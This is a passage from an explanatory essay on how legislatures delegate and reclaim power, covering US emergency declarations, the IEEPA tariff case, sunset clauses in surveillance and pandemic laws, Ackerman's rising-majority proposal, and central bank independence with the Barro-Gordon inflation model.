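Congress had made little use of its stronger position. Neither house voted on ending an emergency under the act until 2019, although the act required them to consider doing so every six months. The President's veto therefore cannot be the only explanation for Congress's inaction during most of that time. Many emergencies were the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments, and members of Congress often supported those sanctions.

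In 2019, Congress gave President Trump $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, far less than he wanted. He declared an emergency to spend military construction funds on a wall. The House voted 245 to 182 for a resolution to end the emergency, and the Senate passed it 59 to 41. Under the 1976 act as Congress first wrote it, those votes would have ended the emergency. But Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds, and the emergency continued.

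Some members may have voted against Trump because they expected his veto to make their votes harmless. That could explain part of the majority, but nine of the 59 senators would have had to change sides to save the emergency under the old rule.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. The first concerned Iran during the hostage crisis of 1979, and the President renewed it again in November 2025. Of the 33 emergencies declared up to 14 September 2001, nine had been renewed in the year before the list was last updated. Dozens of later ones also remain in effect.

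The annual expiry has had little effect. An emergency over Russian uranium expired in 2013, but the President had already declared another that protected the same property. A second Iran emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late, but the President renewed it anyway. Another, from 1980, seems to have been neither renewed nor terminated.

Renewing an emergency takes so little effort that it can happen when Congress is barely in session. Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026) found four renewals in the Congressional Record for a Thursday in November when the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds. A long-running danger may justify long-running sanctions, so the number of emergencies does not by itself prove abuse. But because renewal does not require Congress's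 approval, the record does not show which emergencies Congress still supports.

### The tariff case

After declaring an emergency, Presidents most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets them respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad by blocking property, banning transactions and regulating imports, among other powers. In early 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and over the trade deficit, then used IEEPA to impose tariffs of 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico, 10% on most goods from China, and at least 10% on imports from all trading partners. He changed the rates often, and by April most Chinese goods faced a total of 145%.

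No President had used IEEPA for tariffs before. In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that the act does not authorise them. Tariffs are taxes, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. IEEPA lists many things the President may do but does not mention tariffs or duties, and the government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax.

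Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for those three, pointed out that the government's reading would let the President impose unlimited tariffs by declaring an emergency. He noted that the government said courts could not review the declaration, and that Congress could stop the President only with a veto-proof majority.

Justice Neil Gorsuch developed this into an argument about how courts should read any grant of power. A private principal can simply withdraw an agent's authority. But if a court reads a doubtful statute as giving the President a power, Gorsuch wrote, that power "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve", because any President who values his own authority will veto a bill to take it back.

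Reading IEEPA too broadly is a harder mistake for Congress to correct than reading it too narrowly. If a court reads it too narrowly, Congress can pass a law that clearly grants the tariff power, and the President will gladly sign it. But Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to take the power back over a veto. So when a statute is unclear, withholding the power is the safer mistake. This argument is weaker in a real emergency, when Congress may be too slow to grant a power that the President needs at once.

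Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, thought Congress was in a stronger position than this suggests and concluded that it "holds the cards". It has taken back presidential powers before, and it can use appropriations, new legislation and its control over appointments as leverage. Either house can refuse to approve spending unless the President accepts limits.

His point about money is a good one. Funding stops unless both houses renew it, so the President needs a majority in each house to keep it, and Congress can end it without the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto. Gorsuch conceded that Congress might sometimes use its power over funding to persuade a President not to veto a bill.

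Kavanaugh's examples are less convincing. One, the Case-Church Amendment of 1973, cut off funds for American fighting in Indochina, but it passed with more than two-thirds of the votes in each house. President George W. Bush had asked for another, the Military Commissions Act of 2006. Neither shows a bare majority taking a power back from a President who was set on keeping it.

The border wall is also a problem for his argument. Congress used its control of spending to refuse most of the money for the wall, but the President used an emergency power to spend other money on it. Tariffs are even harder to stop by withholding money, because they bring in revenue and cost little to collect. Congress could threaten to withhold funding for something else the President wants, but if he refused to give in, members would have to carry out the threat and accept the damage.

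*Learning Resources* returned the tariff power to Congress without a congressional vote, but only because the Court found that Congress had never given that power away in IEEPA. The ruling does not help Congress take back a power that it clearly granted.

The practical effect may also be limited. Kavanaugh listed five other statutes under which a President could impose many of the same tariffs. They come with restrictions that IEEPA lacks. One allows a surcharge of at most 15% for 150 days, and others require an investigation first. The ruling did not end the emergencies either. Trump ended the IEEPA tariffs on the day of the decision, but a month later he renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year, according to the Brennan Center.

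### Waiting periods and faster votes

After *Chadha*, Congress looked for checks that would satisfy the Court. The simplest is a "report-and-wait" rule, which requires an agency to tell Congress what it plans to do and then wait for a set period, perhaps 45 days, before doing it. Members can use the time to ask questions, negotiate changes or pass a law. The Court mentioned such rules with approval in *Chadha*.

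Some statutes count only days on which Congress is in session, because a 45-day waiting period could otherwise pass while it is in recess. One statute starts with a 30-day wait, extends it if Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, and extends it again if the President vetoes that resolution. The Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether Congress may lengthen a delay this way, because it somewhat resembles a legislative veto.

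A waiting period gives Congress more time without changing the number of votes it needs. It suits a planned reorganisation better than an emergency, in which the President may have to act before anyone can review the decision. Congress can allow a limited temporary measure during the wait. For example, a President who asks Congress to cancel spending it has already approved may in some circumstances withhold the money while Congress decides.

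Congress can also give itself a faster way to vote. Under fast-track procedures, a committee cannot block a resolution by refusing to act on it, debate has a time limit, and members cannot amend the text. The National Emergencies Act contains rules like these, which allowed opponents of the border wall to get a vote in 2019 even though the leaders of the Senate supported the President.

But each house can change its own procedures by majority vote, even those set by statute. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days for resolutions ending the emergencies behind the tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. The deadlines for a vote therefore never arrived. The Senate voted 51 to 48 in April to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs, but the House did not vote on it that year, which spared representatives a vote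 that might have forced some of them to choose between the President and their constituents.

Even if Congress does vote to disapprove, the President will normally veto the resolution. Disapproval works best after a change of President. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress has cancelled a previous administration's regulations with the new President's signature. Disapproval can also work against a body whose policy the President does not control, or when a President decides that a veto would be too unpopular. These exceptions are useful, but none restrains a President who is determined to keep using a power of his own.

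### Requiring approval

Alternatively, a law can make the power expire unless Congress votes to continue it. The President then needs a majority in both houses to keep the power, and his veto does not help him because there is no bill to veto. Members who would rather not take a position can no longer preserve the power by doing nothing.

A bill that Senator Mike Lee introduced in 2019 would have applied this to emergencies. A President could declare one and act immediately, but the emergency would lapse after 30 days unless both houses approved it, and later renewals would also need their approval. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) describes a similar proposal by the legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver, which combines short expiry periods and congressional approval with closer review by the courts.

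If such a law had been in force in 2019, the border emergency would almost certainly have ended within weeks, because the House opposed it by 63 votes and either house could have blocked its renewal. A President could still try to declare the same emergency again on the thirty-first day, so the law would have to forbid that.

Some lawyers object that requiring Congress's approval for an executive action to continue amounts to a legislative veto, because either house can end the action by refusing to vote for it. They object for the same reason to the REINS Act, a bill that would stop major regulations from taking effect without Congress's approval. The bill's supporters reply that approving a rule would still take a joint resolution, which passes both houses and goes to the President. They add that major rules would be only proposals from agencies, which Congress is always free to reject.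 No court has decided the question, because Congress has never enacted the bill.

The reply seems stronger for emergencies than for regulations. If a statute grants a power for only 30 days, a house that declines to extend it does not cancel anything the President still has a right to do. The position is less clear if Congress leaves an agency's existing authority in place and adds an approval requirement.

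The practical objection is more serious. Congress might support an emergency declaration but fail to approve it in time because members were arguing about something else, so sanctions on a hostile government could lapse by accident. With dozens of emergencies to consider every year, leaders would be tempted to combine them in one resolution, and members would have to accept the bad ones to keep the good ones. Congress could reduce the problem by moving long-standing sanctions into ordinary statutes, which would leave fewer emergencies to vote on.

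No general requirement of this kind seems to have become law by December 2026. In late November, Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, was still urging Congress to begin enacting constraints. The reform faces the same obstacle it is meant to remove, because a bill that takes power from the President needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

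Congress could have the bill take effect in the next presidential term, so that the President who signs it gives up less. It could also put the requirement into a spending bill that he needs. The best opportunity comes when a President asks for a new power, as Hoover did in 1932, because Congress can still refuse. It could then grant the power for a short period, require a vote to renew it, and provide that the power ends if a court strikes down the renewal requirement.

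## Sunset clauses in emergency and surveillance laws

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Suppose a chamber has 435 members, of whom 200 want to keep a surveillance power, 200 want to end it and 35 would abstain. Supporters cannot win a vote to renew the power and opponents cannot win a vote to repeal it, so by default it continues if the law is permanent and ends if the law has a sunset clause.

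A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause because it only requires someone to examine the law and report on it. The law continues even if nobody reads the report. Some laws set an end date but let the delegate extend it without the legislature's approval, as US Presidents do when they renew emergencies by publishing a notice. A renewal vote is also a weak check if the delegate has chosen the legislators who vote, as Hitler had when the Enabling Act came up for renewal in 1937.

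### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The act gave investigators wider powers to search, wiretap and demand records, and sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Walker (2003) writes in *Sunrise, Sunset* that by April 2003 Republicans led by Senator Orrin Hatch were trying to repeal the expiry dates. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent.

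The other two kept an end date. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone under a single court order, and the other, Section 215, let investigators demand business records. Congress put the same end date on a 2004 provision about "lone wolf" suspects, who have no known link to a foreign group. It then renewed all three several times with little change.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was using Section 215 to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The Senate could not agree on a renewal by the next deadline, in June 2015, so the three provisions lapsed. A day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which renewed them but ended the bulk collection.

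They lapsed again in March 2020. The Senate voted 80 to 16 in May to revive them with amendments, but President Trump threatened a veto and the two houses never agreed on a bill.

Investigators lost less in 2020 than this suggests. They could still use the expired powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse, and they kept older tools such as grand jury subpoenas. The NSA had already shut down what remained of its phone records programme. A federal oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no terrorism investigation in which the bulk collection of phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome.

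### Section 702 and the lapse of June 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act matters much more to the government. It lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the general procedures once a year, so the agencies do not need a separate order for each target. The agencies also collect messages between those foreigners and Americans, which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search without a warrant.

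In August 2007, Congress passed a temporary surveillance law that was to last 180 days. It expired in February 2008, and five months later Congress enacted Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), every renewal since has set a new end date, and Congress has made most of its changes to the section through these renewals.

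A sunset deadline gives people who want to broaden a power the same opportunity as people who want to narrow it. In 2024 Congress tightened the rules for FBI searches and banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target, but it also let the agencies collect information on drug trafficking and widened the range of companies that have to help them.

The 2024 renewal of Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. House leaders lost votes on a five-year renewal and on the 18-month renewal Trump had demanded, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported, and Congress settled for a ten-day extension. The House then passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, but the House and Senate could not agree on reforms, so Congress added another 45 days. Before that extension ended, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Democrats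 turned against renewal, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). After another failed House vote, the section expired for the first time on 12 June.

Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, and that companies must keep obeying them. The court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, three months before the lapse. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the last day of that collection as 17 March 2027.

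After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so they could not sustain anything like the present programme this way. In June, two Senate committee chairmen wrote to the administration suggesting that, if necessary, it draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. A President who issued such an order would be relying on his own claim to the power in place of the expired statute.

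In November the Attorney General and the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore Section 702. By mid-November Congress had not decided whether to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding it so late, without adequate debate and a vote. They also want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches for Americans' messages.

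### Two pandemic laws

The UK Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020. Most of its emergency powers were set to expire after two years. Every six months, the House of Commons voted on a motion that the temporary powers "should not yet expire". If the Commons had rejected it, ministers would have had to end the powers within 21 days. The Commons approved the motion by 330 to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a recorded vote in October 2021.

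The Commons had to accept or reject the whole package, so members could not easily act on evidence about any one power. In May 2020, prosecutors reviewed 44 charges under the act's powers over people who might be infectious and found that every one was wrong. Members still kept those powers at the next two votes. Ministers ended them in late 2021, after dropping some others, including a few they had never used.

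Most of what was left of the act expired on schedule in March 2022. By then the government could easily do without it, because it had imposed England's lockdowns mainly under a 1984 public health law. Parliament also moved some useful parts of the act, such as rules for video court hearings, into permanent law.

Hungary's government could already issue emergency decrees, but they lapsed after fifteen days unless parliament extended them. On 30 March 2020 parliament voted, by 137 to 53, to extend them all until the government declared the emergency over. Parliament could withdraw the authorisation, but Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's coalition held two-thirds of the seats. The opposition had asked for an end date. A week before the vote, it had been able to block an attempt to fast-track the bill because fast-tracking required a four-fifths majority.

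Parliament repealed the authorisation in June 2020, so the missing end date did not lead to permanent rule under that act. But on the same day it passed another law, which let the government declare a six-month medical emergency and extend it without a parliamentary vote. When the government declared a new general emergency in November, parliament authorised its decrees for 90 days and then renewed the authorisation. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government declared a war-related emergency, which parliament kept extending, usually for about six months at a time. These later authorisations had end dates, but that made little difference because the same coalition could win every renewal.

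### Whether renewal debates bring new evidence

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, makes the best case that renewals can be useful. A legislature responding to a new danger knows little about it, but if the first law is temporary, members decide again after they have seen how it worked. Kysar (2011), however, finds that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information.

Research on anti-terrorism laws mostly supports Kysar. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, asked whether the clauses improved scrutiny before a law passed and review afterwards, but had few cases to study because only two federal anti-terrorism statutes in Australia contained one. *Do sunset clauses work* (2016) covers two Australian and three British laws. It infers from the debates that members wanted to revisit measures passed in haste, but concludes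 that the clauses did not enable parliament to hold the government to account. In a 2010 study, the political scientist John Finn also doubted that sunset clauses produce the deliberation their supporters promise.

One of the Australian cases shows how a legislature can renew a power despite good evidence against it. In 2003 the federal parliament let the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) question and detain people who were not suspects, in order to gather intelligence. The powers were to last three years, but in 2006 parliament renewed them for ten. ASIO never used the power to detain, and in 2012 the government's independent monitor recommended repealing it. Parliament extended it again in 2014. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that politics would also decide the next renewal, whatever the official review found. Parliament abolished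 the detention power in 2020 but widened the power to question.

The history of Section 215 is more encouraging, although the new evidence came from a leak rather than the renewal process. When Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011, most members probably did not know about the bulk collection. After the leak, the deadline forced them to respond to what they had learned. De Vries and Molloy, in *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws*, similarly conclude that expiry dates can restore accountability only if somebody carries out a high-quality, evidence-based review.

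Section 702 is between these cases. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The approaching deadline may explain part of the drop, because the bureau knew it would have to defend its record. But the FBI introduced its approval procedures before Congress made them law in 2024, so the renewal vote cannot explain the whole drop.

### Whether an expiry date helps bad laws pass

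Critics call the sunset clause a "spoonful of sugar", a phrase McGarrity and colleagues quote, because legislators who would reject a drastic permanent law may accept a temporary one. If later renewals are routine, the law becomes permanent in practice. The fourteen PATRIOT Act provisions and ASIO's powers fit this pattern.

Defenders of sunset clauses reply that in a crisis the realistic alternative is a permanent law. The Senate's version of the PATRIOT Act had no expiry dates and passed 96 to 1. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that expiry dates could have made many of the problems with the 2001 and 2002 authorisations for military force less severe. Congress passed both without expiry dates, and presidents have used the 2001 authorisation against groups that did not exist when it passed. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets*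 adds that without a deadline, the phone records programme might have survived the Snowden leaks intact.

The defenders seem right about laws that would pass easily without a sunset clause. The objection is stronger when the vote is close, because an end date may win the last few votes needed. A legislator in that position could ask whether she would vote for the law if it were permanent. If not, she needs a reason to think renewal will be harder to win than the first vote.

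### Rising majorities

Ackerman (2004), a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a way to make each renewal of emergency powers harder to win after a terrorist attack. He was concerned above all with the power to detain people on suspicion. He admired the Roman dictator's traditional six-month term but thought modern states should not replace their elected leaders in a crisis.

Under his plan, the executive could act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature was not in session. The emergency would then end unless a majority approved it for two or three months. Each later renewal would last two months and need more votes than the one before, up to 80%. In a chamber of 435 members, if everyone votes, the numbers are:

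| Vote | Share needed | Votes to continue | Votes to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approval | Majority | 218 | 218 |
| First renewal | 60% | 261 | 175 |
| Second renewal | 70% | 305 | 131 |
| Later renewals | 80% | 348 | 88 |

A governing party with 240 seats could approve the emergency by itself, but it would need 21 votes from other parties at the first renewal, 65 at the second and 108 at the third. Because it would depend on its opponents to extend the emergency, the party would have trouble using it as an election issue. Ackerman also expected the executive to use its powers more carefully if it had to win over more members every two months. Cautious members could vote for the emergency at first, when it would pass anyway, then oppose it later without looking weak on terrorism.

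Ackerman recognised that an executive needing opposition votes under this plan would have a strong reason to hide its mistakes, so he would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents. To stop a government from simply declaring the same emergency again, he would lower the threshold by only one step every two months after an emergency ended.

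A harder objection to answer is that 88 members could end powers that the country still needed, or demand an unrelated favour for their votes. Ackerman expected an overwhelming majority to hold together if attacks continued. He also criticised Poland's constitution for allowing only one extension whatever the circumstances, because a government that still faces a real danger may then break the law. His own plan also carries this risk, though to a lesser degree.

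The House votes on Section 702 in 2026 illustrate how demanding Ackerman's thresholds are, although he did not design them for ordinary surveillance laws. The three-year renewal won 235 votes and would have failed under a 60% threshold. The 45-day extension passed by 261 to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026), which is exactly 60% of all members but just over 70% of those who voted. A law would therefore have to specify whether the threshold applies to all members or only to those voting.

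South Africa has a milder version. Under section 37 of its constitution, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension, for up to three months, takes a simple majority, or 201 of the 400 members. Every further extension takes 60%, or 240. Ackerman called this a breakthrough but noted that the African National Congress, which held 266 seats at the time, could have extended an emergency indefinitely by itself. Hungary's parliament has 199 seats, so the 137 members who voted for the March 2020 act would also have met a 60% threshold, but would have fallen three votes short of 70%.

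During the pandemic, the South African government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute instead of a state of emergency under section 37. A minister then extended it month by month for two years without a vote in the Assembly. Section 37's strict rule may have led the government to choose a state of disaster, which gives it less power, but the rule did not make it return to the Assembly for permission.

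### When a sunset ends a power

The powers that actually ended were ones the state could do without when they expired. American investigators had other ways to get records in 2020, and British ministers no longer needed most of the Coronavirus Act in 2022. By contrast, the US government claims that over 60% of the President's daily briefing draws on Section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Members of Congress who want reforms can delay renewing that section, but few want to be responsible for losing the intelligence.

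Expiry dates become a less reliable limit over time, because a state tends to become more dependent on a power the longer it uses it. An office that has let an AI system handle its claims for five years, and no longer employs anyone who can do the work, may still hold a renewal vote, but it would struggle to process claims if it voted no.

A transition clause can help with this. Because surveillance under Section 702 continued after June 2026, members of Congress could refuse a renewal they disliked without immediately cutting off the intelligence. The clause also gives the government up to a year to arrange something else. But it removes much of the pressure to agree, and the government may spend the year lobbying for the old power instead of preparing to work without it.

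A power can outlast its sunset date even if the government can manage without it, as ASIO's unused power to detain shows. For the power to lapse, some legislators must also want it to end and be able to win or block the vote. Legislators in Washington could do so when privacy-minded Republicans joined Democrats against their own leaders, but those in Budapest could not. Quandt, in *The economic effects of sunset laws*, reports a similar pattern in American states, where such laws work best if the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. The threat is less credible if the government can get the same power from another law, so a legislature that writes a sunset clause also needs to check which other laws the government could use after the power expires.

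## Central bank independence

Governments that make their central banks independent deliberately give up a power in a way that they cannot easily reverse, whereas sunset clauses make it easier for a legislature to take a power back. A central bank controls short-term interest rates. When it cuts them, people borrow and spend more, which tends to raise output and employment for a year or two and prices after that. A politician facing an election may want the extra output and jobs and worry less about the higher prices. In most rich countries, politicians can no longer order a cut or freely dismiss the officials who refuse one.

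Many economists regard central bank independence as one of the most successful delegations in modern government, though it is often narrower than the word "independence" suggests. Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), distinguish goal independence from instrument independence. A bank with goal independence chooses its own goal, such as 2% inflation, while a bank with only instrument independence chooses how to reach a goal set by someone else. If the retired teacher tells her investment manager what income she needs and leaves the portfolio to him, he has instrument independence. If he also decides how much income she needs, he has goal independence.

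### The temptation to surprise people

The usual case for independence comes from Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the argument in 1983. A plan to keep inflation low can be time-inconsistent, meaning that a government sincerely announces it but later prefers to depart from it, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

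Suppose that output depends on surprise inflation:

y = ȳ + a(π − πᵉ)

Here y is output, ȳ is its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages. If prices rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. The number a measures how strongly output responds. The government dislikes inflation but likes extra output, so it tries to minimise this loss:

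L = ½π² − λ(y − ȳ)

The number λ measures how much it values extra output. Events then happen in this order:

1. Workers and firms form their expectation, πᵉ, and sign contracts.
2. The government chooses π. Since it can no longer change πᵉ, its loss is ½π² − aλ(π − πᵉ). A little more inflation adds π to the loss per unit and takes away aλ, so the government raises inflation until π = aλ.
3. People understand this in advance, so they expect aλ from the start. There is no surprise, and output stays at ȳ.

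If a = 0.5 and λ = 8, inflation is 4%. The table shows why a promise of zero inflation doesn't help. (A negative loss is a gain.)

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Output compared with normal | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | No change | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | 2 higher | −8 |
| 4% | 4% | No change | 8 |
| 4% | 0% | 2 lower | 16 |

The government does better by choosing 4% whatever people expect, so it ends up in the third row, though it would prefer the first. It could reach the first row only by making itself unable to choose 4% later.

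The model exaggerates the problem. It assumes the choice is made only once, but real governments have reputations to protect, and Barro and Gordon showed that this can hold inflation down. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), also objected that the central bankers he knew were not trying to push employment above its normal level, but the theory is about what politicians would do in their place. President Richard Nixon, for example, pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to loosen monetary policy before the 1972 election, and the White House tapes recorded some of this pressure.

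### A conservative banker or a contract

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If the banker's λ is 2 instead of 8, inflation in the example falls from 4% to 1%. The government gains by choosing a delegate whose goals differ from its own, which is the exception to the ally principle that Gilardi describes.

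In this simple model, the ideal banker would not care about output at all. Rogoff's own model includes shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil. A central bank can limit the harm to employment by tolerating higher inflation for a while, but a banker who cared only about prices would refuse. Rogoff's best banker is therefore more averse to inflation than the government but still gives some weight to employment.

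Carl Walsh's *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995) avoids this trade-off by changing the banker's incentives. In its model, the banker shares the government's goals but pays a penalty, t, for each point of inflation, and so chooses π = aλ − t. A penalty of 4 brings inflation to zero. Because the penalty per point is the same in good times and bad, the banker still has the right incentive to respond to an oil shock.

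New Zealand came closest to trying this. Its 1989 law required the governor to agree on an inflation target with the finance minister and allowed the government to dismiss a governor who performed badly. When inflation went above the target range in the mid-1990s, the governor, Don Brash, kept his job. That may have been sensible, but it shows that someone has to decide whether to impose the penalty.

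Bennett McCallum made this a general objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995). A government that is tempted to create surprise inflation will also be tempted not to enforce a contract against it, so delegation may only move the problem. The same objection would apply to an AI system that set interest rates. It would have no election to win, but if ministers could retrain it whenever they disliked its decisions, people would have little more reason to trust it than to trust the ministers.

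McCallum's objection is right about any arrangement the government can undo quickly and quietly. But repealing a law takes time and happens in public. By the time the law is repealed, people will already expect higher inflation, so it won't surprise them.

### The evidence on inflation

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), compared central bank independence with economic performance in 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. They measured independence by combining two existing indices, based mainly on central bank laws. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and average inflation of about 3%. Spain and New Zealand were near the bottom of the index and averaged about 8%. Independence had no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so lower inflation seemed to have no downside, as the model predicts.

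Sixteen countries is a small sample, and a correlation among them doesn't show causation. An index based on laws can also miss what happens in practice. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) scored the laws of 72 countries and found that legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where the central bank governor changed more often, though governments may dismiss governors because inflation is already high.

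The most serious difficulty is that a public that hates inflation may demand both low inflation and an independent bank. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and their politicians might have kept prices stable under any law. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that the financial industry's opposition to inflation explained both low inflation and central bank independence. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that legal independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries once they allowed for other factors, such as openness to trade.

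Studies of changes within a country partly address this problem, because national attitudes change slowly. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) found that reforms to increase independence reduced inflation most in countries with moderate constraints on politicians. Governments under weak constraints could ignore the new law, while those under strong constraints already had reasonably good policy. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) used a newer index covering 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found lower inflation where banks had more legal independence. But many countries reformed their central banks in the 1990s, when inflation was falling almost everywhere.

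Britain offers a sharper test, because the government announced the Bank of England's independence without warning in May 1997. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson (2010) used bond prices to infer what investors expected inflation to be many years ahead. These expectations moved with each piece of economic news before 1997, but mostly did not afterwards. This is good evidence about expectations, through which independence is supposed to work. The new arrangement also included a clearer target and more publicity, so independence may not explain the whole change.

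Turkey weakened its central bank's independence. In July 2018 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who holds that high interest rates cause inflation, gained the power to appoint the bank's governor by himself. He removed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the last two days after a large rate rise. The next governor cut the main rate from 19% in September 2021 to 8.5% in early 2023. Official inflation rose from about 20% to more than 85% in October 2022. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan allowed a new team to raise the rate to 50%, but inflation was still above 30% at the end of 2025.

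The law still let the bank choose its own instruments, so an index based on that clause would not have shown the change. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine also raised prices, but they did so everywhere, and inflation in the euro area peaked at 10.6% in the same month as Turkey's. The comparison is strong evidence against political control of interest rates, though it also shows that independent banks can miss their targets badly.

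Taken together, the studies make it likely that independence lowers inflation where politicians respect it. They don't support a precise estimate of how much.

### London and Frankfurt

Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury must state at least once a year what it means by price stability. Since late 2003 its definition has been 2% inflation in consumer prices. A committee of nine people, four of them from outside the Bank, then votes on interest rates. A Treasury official may attend and speak but has no vote.

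If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the Chancellor of the Exchequer explaining why inflation missed the target, what the committee is doing about it and how long inflation will take to return to the target. The governor wrote the first letter in April 2007. There is no penalty for having to write one, but the governor has to give reasons that economists outside the Bank can check.

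Section 19 of the act still lets the Treasury issue an order directing the Bank on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government has used the power.

A reserve power need not destroy the commitment. In the model only surprise inflation raises output, and a government can hardly surprise anyone by changing the target or by giving an order that it lays before Parliament. The power is not harmless, because a minister could still give such an order for another reason, such as keeping the state's borrowing cheap. But it does show that a principal can keep a public override without giving up most of the benefit of delegating.

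The European Central Bank (ECB) is not subject to such an override. The EU's treaties make price stability its primary objective and forbid it to take instructions from governments or EU institutions. The ECB itself decided what price stability means, and in 2021 it changed its target from "below, but close to" 2% to 2%. It therefore has some goal independence, which the Bank of England lacks.

| | Bank of England | European Central Bank | US Federal Reserve |
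|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the aim | The Treasury sets the figure | The treaties name price stability, and the bank sets the figure | Congress names employment, stable prices and moderate long-term rates, and the Fed sets the inflation figure |
| Who can override a rate decision | The Treasury, in extreme circumstances, for up to three months | Nobody | Nobody, short of a new law |
| Who can change the arrangement | Parliament, by ordinary law | All member states together, by amending the treaties | Congress, by ordinary law |

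An EU member state cannot freely remove the governor of its own central bank. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption agency barred the central bank's governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from office on suspicion of bribery. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision in 2019 because Latvia had not given the court enough evidence of serious misconduct.

Treaty protection makes the ECB's independence very credible, but also makes design mistakes very hard to correct. In 1993 Germany's constitutional court accepted that putting monetary policy beyond the reach of elected bodies restricted democracy, but allowed it because the task was narrow. In 2020 the same court objected that the ECB had not shown how it weighed a huge bond-buying programme against its effects outside that task, such as those on savers and house prices.

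### Tucker's tests

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asks in *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy may properly put a policy in the hands of officials insulated from politics. He treats such officials as trustees, the delegates at the far end of Majone's scale. In outline, he would allow the delegation only if:

1. legislators can specify the goal;
2. society's preferences about it are reasonably stable;
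3. politicians have trouble committing themselves to it;
4. the agency's instruments can be expected to work, and experts outside the agency can judge its performance;
5. the agency will not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses.

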